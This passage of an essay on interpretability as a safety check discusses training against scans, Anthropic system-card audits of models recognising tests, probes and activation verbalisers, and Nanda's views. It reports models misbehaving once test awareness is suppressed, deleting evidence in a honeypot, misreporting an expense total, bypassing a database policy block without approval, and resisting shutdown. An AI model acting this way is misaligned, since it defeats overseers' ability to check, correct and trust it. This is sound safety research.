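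A researcher who only looks at finished models and picks the best one applies much less pressure, but some remains. Imagine that a scan wrongly passes 5% of deceptive models, and that a company trains 20 models, all of them deceptive, until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Amodei plans to inspect models repeatedly. His 2025 essay compares this to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see how the treatment is going. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, an interview with Fridman, he says he would rather look inside a model, verify its properties and keep improving it than try to contain a bad one. This is compatible with his warning if developers split their measurements as they would split data, using some features and prompts to guide the repairs and keeping others for a final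 check that they run once.

### What training with interpretability can be said to cost

Taken literally, Amodei's rule that "we should never train for interpretability" forbids Circuit Condensation. The method rewards a small circuit, which is less dangerous than rewarding a circuit that looks *safe*, but the swap test on the name task shows that even this milder training affects what researchers conclude. Anyone who used the condensed circuit's score to judge how well people understand GPT-2 would be badly misled. This is much less of a problem if researchers keep the original model and test their conclusions on it, as Senthil Kumar did.

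The natural defence of training that changes what a model learns is that developers can still test the model's behaviour, but Amodei wanted the X-ray for situations that behavioural tests don't cover. Wang and colleagues tested behaviour with the added direction switched off, and they insist that a less sycophantic model needs separate safety tests before anyone calls it safer. Because they judged success by the models' answers, their main results can't establish whether the sycophancy feature is still a good measure of sycophancy after training.

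Another reply is that developers have less to lose than Amodei supposes, because interpretability was never going to be a reliable test. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it doesn't offer a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. But a mediocre test can still be valuable if its mistakes are independent of those of other tests. If behavioural tests and a scan each miss 20% of deceptive models, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%. That rises to 20% if training teaches models to pass the scan whenever they pass the behavioural tests, because the scan then catches no additional models.

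Researchers could measure this loss directly. Masiak and colleagues' planted backdoors would be a good place to start, because researchers know which units contain the behaviour and can trigger it at will. They could train a model to lower one measure of the backdoor's activity, then test whether that measure and a second one not used in training still detect a working backdoor.

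## What has been achieved on production models

A company about to release a large model often doesn't know what it is looking for, unlike researchers who plant a backdoor in a small one. Outsiders usually can't repeat the company's experiments because it keeps the weights private. Much of what outsiders know about the insides of these models comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model.

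Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's features at two points in post-training, then suppressed some of those that had changed. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this as the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before its release, as far as Anthropic knew.

### Features that grew during post-training

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot, a copy of the model saved during post-training. They checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots, then applied it to an early snapshot and to the final model. Using one autoencoder for both avoided the problem of random seeds. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens in a set of prompts and ranked the features by how much the average changed between the two models.

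Four of the sets were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model can delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window when deletions are not logged. The "fake or suspicious content" feature rose more than any other on two of these sets, and came third and fifth on the other two. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content, and writing about AI safety also reached the top ten on at least one set.

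On one of the sets, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the rise there can't have come from the model's remarks that the scenario looked like a test. Features hardly changed on ordinary documents like those used in pre-training. Anthropic thinks the model could perhaps recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent. But the scenarios in the prompt-only set closely resembled ones from training, so the rise there may partly reflect the model's familiarity with that kind of story.

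The ranking also shows how little a label can explain. On the set about financial crimes, a person had labelled the feature that rose most "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". The feature may respond to role-play more generally, but a reader couldn't tell that from the label.

Some features became less active, including one that responds to mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas and another that responds to jailbreak attempts describing misaligned AIs. These declines are the closest match to what Amodei wanted to be able to report, and Anthropic takes them as a sign that the model's alignment really improved. But the researchers didn't report turning the features back up to see whether the bad behaviour returned, so the declines could be a cause of the improvement or a side effect of it.

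Several features for factual explanation became more active on prompts that test for sycophancy, and the final model was also less sycophantic in behavioural tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to prioritise explaining facts over agreeing with the user. If so, the mechanism that produced the sycophancy could still be in the model.

The researchers also compared models through their outputs alone, by exaggerating the difference between the new model's logits and an older one's:

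$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(\text{logits}_{\text{new}} - \text{logits}_{\text{old}}\right)$$

If a word's logit rose from 1 to 2 and $\alpha$ is 1, the amplified logit is 3. The amplified model more often mentioned being tested than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often did so earlier in its answer. It was also blunter, sometimes opening with an offer of "a reality check". This method can reveal a tendency that rarely appears in normal answers, but it can't locate the cause.

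### Suppressing the sense of being tested

The researchers tested whether these features affected behaviour by steering the model away from 14 directions. Four were the features that had grown, and six were other features, such as one for living in a simulation or dream. They computed the remaining four by subtracting activations on pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

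| Set of prompts | Model mentions testing | Misbehaviour, normally | Misbehaviour, at most, with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the synthetic honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but suppressing only some of them led to misbehaviour. In the maintenance-window scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete the evidence and didn't say it suspected a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect what the model does even when it doesn't mention the test.

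Suppressing ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones produced no misbehaviour, so suppressing the chosen features did more than generally disrupt the model. The comparison is less informative for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers didn't scale those to the same length. They also chose the strengths by trial and error. Anthropic concedes that steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning in the case of the deleted files. The result for research sabotage is weak too, since a few percent of 50 prompts is only one or a few failures.

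Steering can activate a path that a model never normally uses, so the researchers also looked at ordinary behaviour. They sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots from the early snapshot. Even among answers that didn't mention testing, the activity of the four features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the features matter without steering, but they explain little of the variation between answers.

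Anthropic concludes that the rise in the "fake or suspicious content" feature probably caused part of the fall in misbehaviour on these tests. Training must also have improved the model in other ways, because suppressing the same directions in the early snapshot raised misbehaviour much more than it did in the final model, and sometimes above Claude Sonnet 4's rate.

Amodei had imagined training that weakens the circuit behind a bad behaviour. Here the behaviour became rarer partly because something else grew stronger, which may not be active when the model believes a situation is real. Researchers who measured only the bad behaviour's circuit could have missed this.

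The researchers don't know how recognising a test changes what the model does, and they leave the search for a circuit to future work. One possibility is that it simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. They found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but say their experiments were "far from airtight". They searched one layer with one autoencoder, so they could easily have missed a deception feature or a whole circuit for deception.

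### Monitoring later models

Anthropic has since repeated the suppression experiment on other models. According to the website allthings.how's summary of the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, suppressing representations of being tested increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned testing, so counting these mentions would have given little warning. Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the question.

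Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of being tested has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far. The first finding is a correlation, so it does not by itself show that these representations affect behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes monitoring during training. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. The researchers trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), emotions and awareness of being tested. They ran the probes on every reinforcement learning transcript for most of post-training. Another copy of Claude sorted the most suspicious transcripts, and people read the worst of them.

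This covers far more of training than comparing two snapshots would. The researchers sometimes fixed training problems that the probes had revealed, but they never rewarded the model for a good probe score. They therefore avoided the most direct way of making the probes unreliable as a later check, but not every way.

Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. As in the work on Sonnet 4.5, the evidence combines a change during training with a causal test.

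The researchers have also looked for more specific concepts. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of how Anthropic examined an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to estimate which features caused the behaviour under study.

### Reading a model's activations in sentences

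By July 2026, the researchers were also using natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into sentences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how another copy of Claude used this tool to look for places where the sentences conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or contained information missing from it.

In one transcript, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and point out the overlap. At those same tokens, the tool produced the phrases "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The prompt hadn't mentioned a grader. The model's final report gave the double-counted total without the promised note.

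In another case, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a company's database, and the model used a workaround without asking. Just before that, the verbaliser's output implied that the user had already approved the deletion, which the user had not. The model may have represented an approval that never happened, or the verbaliser may have made it up, since these tools are known to invent details. Steering with an edited description would help to distinguish the two explanations.

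Anthropic groups such findings into six themes, including awareness that an action is destructive and awareness of making up facts. Other monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, so they can't show how common the themes are. Most transcripts also came from an early snapshot of the model, which the researchers didn't compare with the released version.

### How this evidence bears on the four claims

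OpenAI's work on the toxic persona also used a released model, GPT-4o. In the table, "part" means whatever the researchers identified inside the model.

| Model and part | Does the part exist? | Does it control the behaviour? | Can people describe it? | Did training change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, fake or suspicious content | Yes, as a feature | Partly | By a label | Yes, it grew |
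| Claude Sonnet 4.5, harmful AI personas | Yes, as features | Not tested | By labels | Yes, they weakened |
| Claude Mythos 5, awareness of a grader | Yes, as a representation | Yes, for how it communicates | By a label | Yes, it grew |
| Claude Opus 5, sentences from activations | Only as a correlate | Not tested | In sentences, perhaps partly invented | Not compared |
| GPT-4o, toxic persona | Yes, as a feature | Yes, in part | By examples and a label | Yes, in an experiment |

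None of these parts is a circuit, because nobody has traced the connections that produce the behaviour. Anthropic's attribution graphs do trace connections in a released model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they don't compare those connections before and after training. The causal evidence is strongest for the persona in GPT-4o, but the training that changed it was an experiment with bad data, not the training that produced the released model.

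Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose system cards are also much longer than those of its main competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google gave only a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and in *GPT 5.5* he calls OpenAI's card "stingy" beside Anthropic's. A short card leaves outsiders with less to check, but the company may still have studied its model's internals.

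### Amodei's target and Nanda's change of mind

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He wanted a test, like a brain scan, that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and many other problems. He thought the field would very likely reach this point within five to ten years, but worried that extremely capable systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

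The target requires some way to count the problems that a scan misses, though it doesn't require circuits. The six themes from Claude Opus 5 are findings and don't include such a count. Planted problems would provide one. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and others had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but a real flaw may be harder to find than a planted one, and nobody would have told the investigators that it exists.

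Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin he no longer saw a realistic path to this. He had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

Part of his reason is that models are too complex and messy for anyone to guarantee that one isn't deceptive, at least before competition pushes companies to deploy very capable systems. His team had also found that simple methods often worked better. A linear probe detected harmful prompts better than sparse autoencoders did, and probes reached 99.9% accuracy even on jailbreaks that got past a model's refusals.

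A probe also takes little enough compute to run on every request, whereas using another language model as a monitor might take 100 times as much. But a probe wouldn't be enough by itself. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, there will be about ten false alarms for every real case. So Nanda wants to layer several imperfect safeguards, including probes.

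Sometimes internal tools were unnecessary. When researchers elsewhere reported that models resisted being shut down, a member of Nanda's team read the models' written reasoning. It showed that they resisted because a shutdown would stop them from finishing a set of maths problems. Telling the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems reduced the resistance to zero, without what might have been months of fruitless searching for a self-preservation circuit.

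Nanda has also seen convincing explanations turn out to be wrong. In one well-known study, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave directions to match. The edit seems to have added a stronger signal for Rome without deleting the original fact. When asked where Barack Obama was born after a mention of the Eiffel Tower, the edited model could answer "Rome". Nanda thinks research on "unlearning" has the same problem and should be called knowledge suppression. His own 2023 explanation of networks that learn groups needed two follow-up papers to correct it, and he says of the latest, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure."

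### The case for full understanding

Wiblin raised the concern that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the other 10%, and that a new model might deceive people in a way older models hadn't. Nanda replied that no field of safety research can offer certainty, and that finding deception with medium reliability would still be very useful.

I think he is right about certainty, but full understanding is still worth pursuing. Someone has to choose what a probe looks for, and Anthropic's researchers trained theirs to detect concerns they had specified in advance. Sparse autoencoders let them notice the rise in "fake or suspicious content" without naming it first, although the autoencoders did worse than probes at detecting a known problem. As researchers get closer to a full account of a model, they depend less on guessing correctly which problem to look for.

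Barez and colleagues still list this ambitious approach among six directions for the field. Training weight-sparse models and decomposing weights are probably best seen as attempts at it, so far mostly in small models.

The survey's main question is whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding could create false confidence. The most direct evidence of a benefit in the system cards is that Anthropic fixed some training problems after its probes exposed them. Judging how much the probes added would require knowing how many of those problems ordinary tests would have found.

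### What it costs to look inside a large model

According to Wiblin, Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3 to train sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open models. The storage is needed for the models' activations. An activation with 4,000 entries takes 8 kilobytes at two bytes per entry, so storing one layer's activations for 10 billion tokens takes 80 terabytes. Storing 25 layers' activations takes 2 petabytes, and each additional model needs its own set.

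The result still covers only part of a model. If Amodei's guess of a billion or more concepts is right, the 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet are at most 3% of the total. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used features from one layer.

Circuits are further behind. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions. OpenAI's researchers needed about a day for each circuit in their tiny weight-sparse models. At that rate, a million circuits would take one person about 4,000 working years, and circuits in an ordinary large model would presumably take longer.

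Researchers will therefore have to automate most of the work, as Anthropic has begun to do by having Claude read the activations of other Claude models. The investigating model may well share blind spots with the model it studies, so people would need to test it on flaws they had planted themselves.
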